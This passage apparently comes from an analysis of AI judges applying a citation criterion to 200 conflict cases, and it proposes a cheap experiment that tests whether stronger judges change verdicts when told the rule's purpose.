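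These results fit the idea that stronger judges are better at applying a rule but not at noticing when it is wrong. However, the judges were told to apply the criteria, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether they noticed a problem. The company could investigate this without the cost of training a reward model. It could show several judges its 200 conflict cases, once with only the citation line and once with an added sentence explaining that the purpose is to identify true answers. If stronger judges changed more of their verdicts from wrong to right, that would be evidence that they can use a rule's purpose when told what it is.
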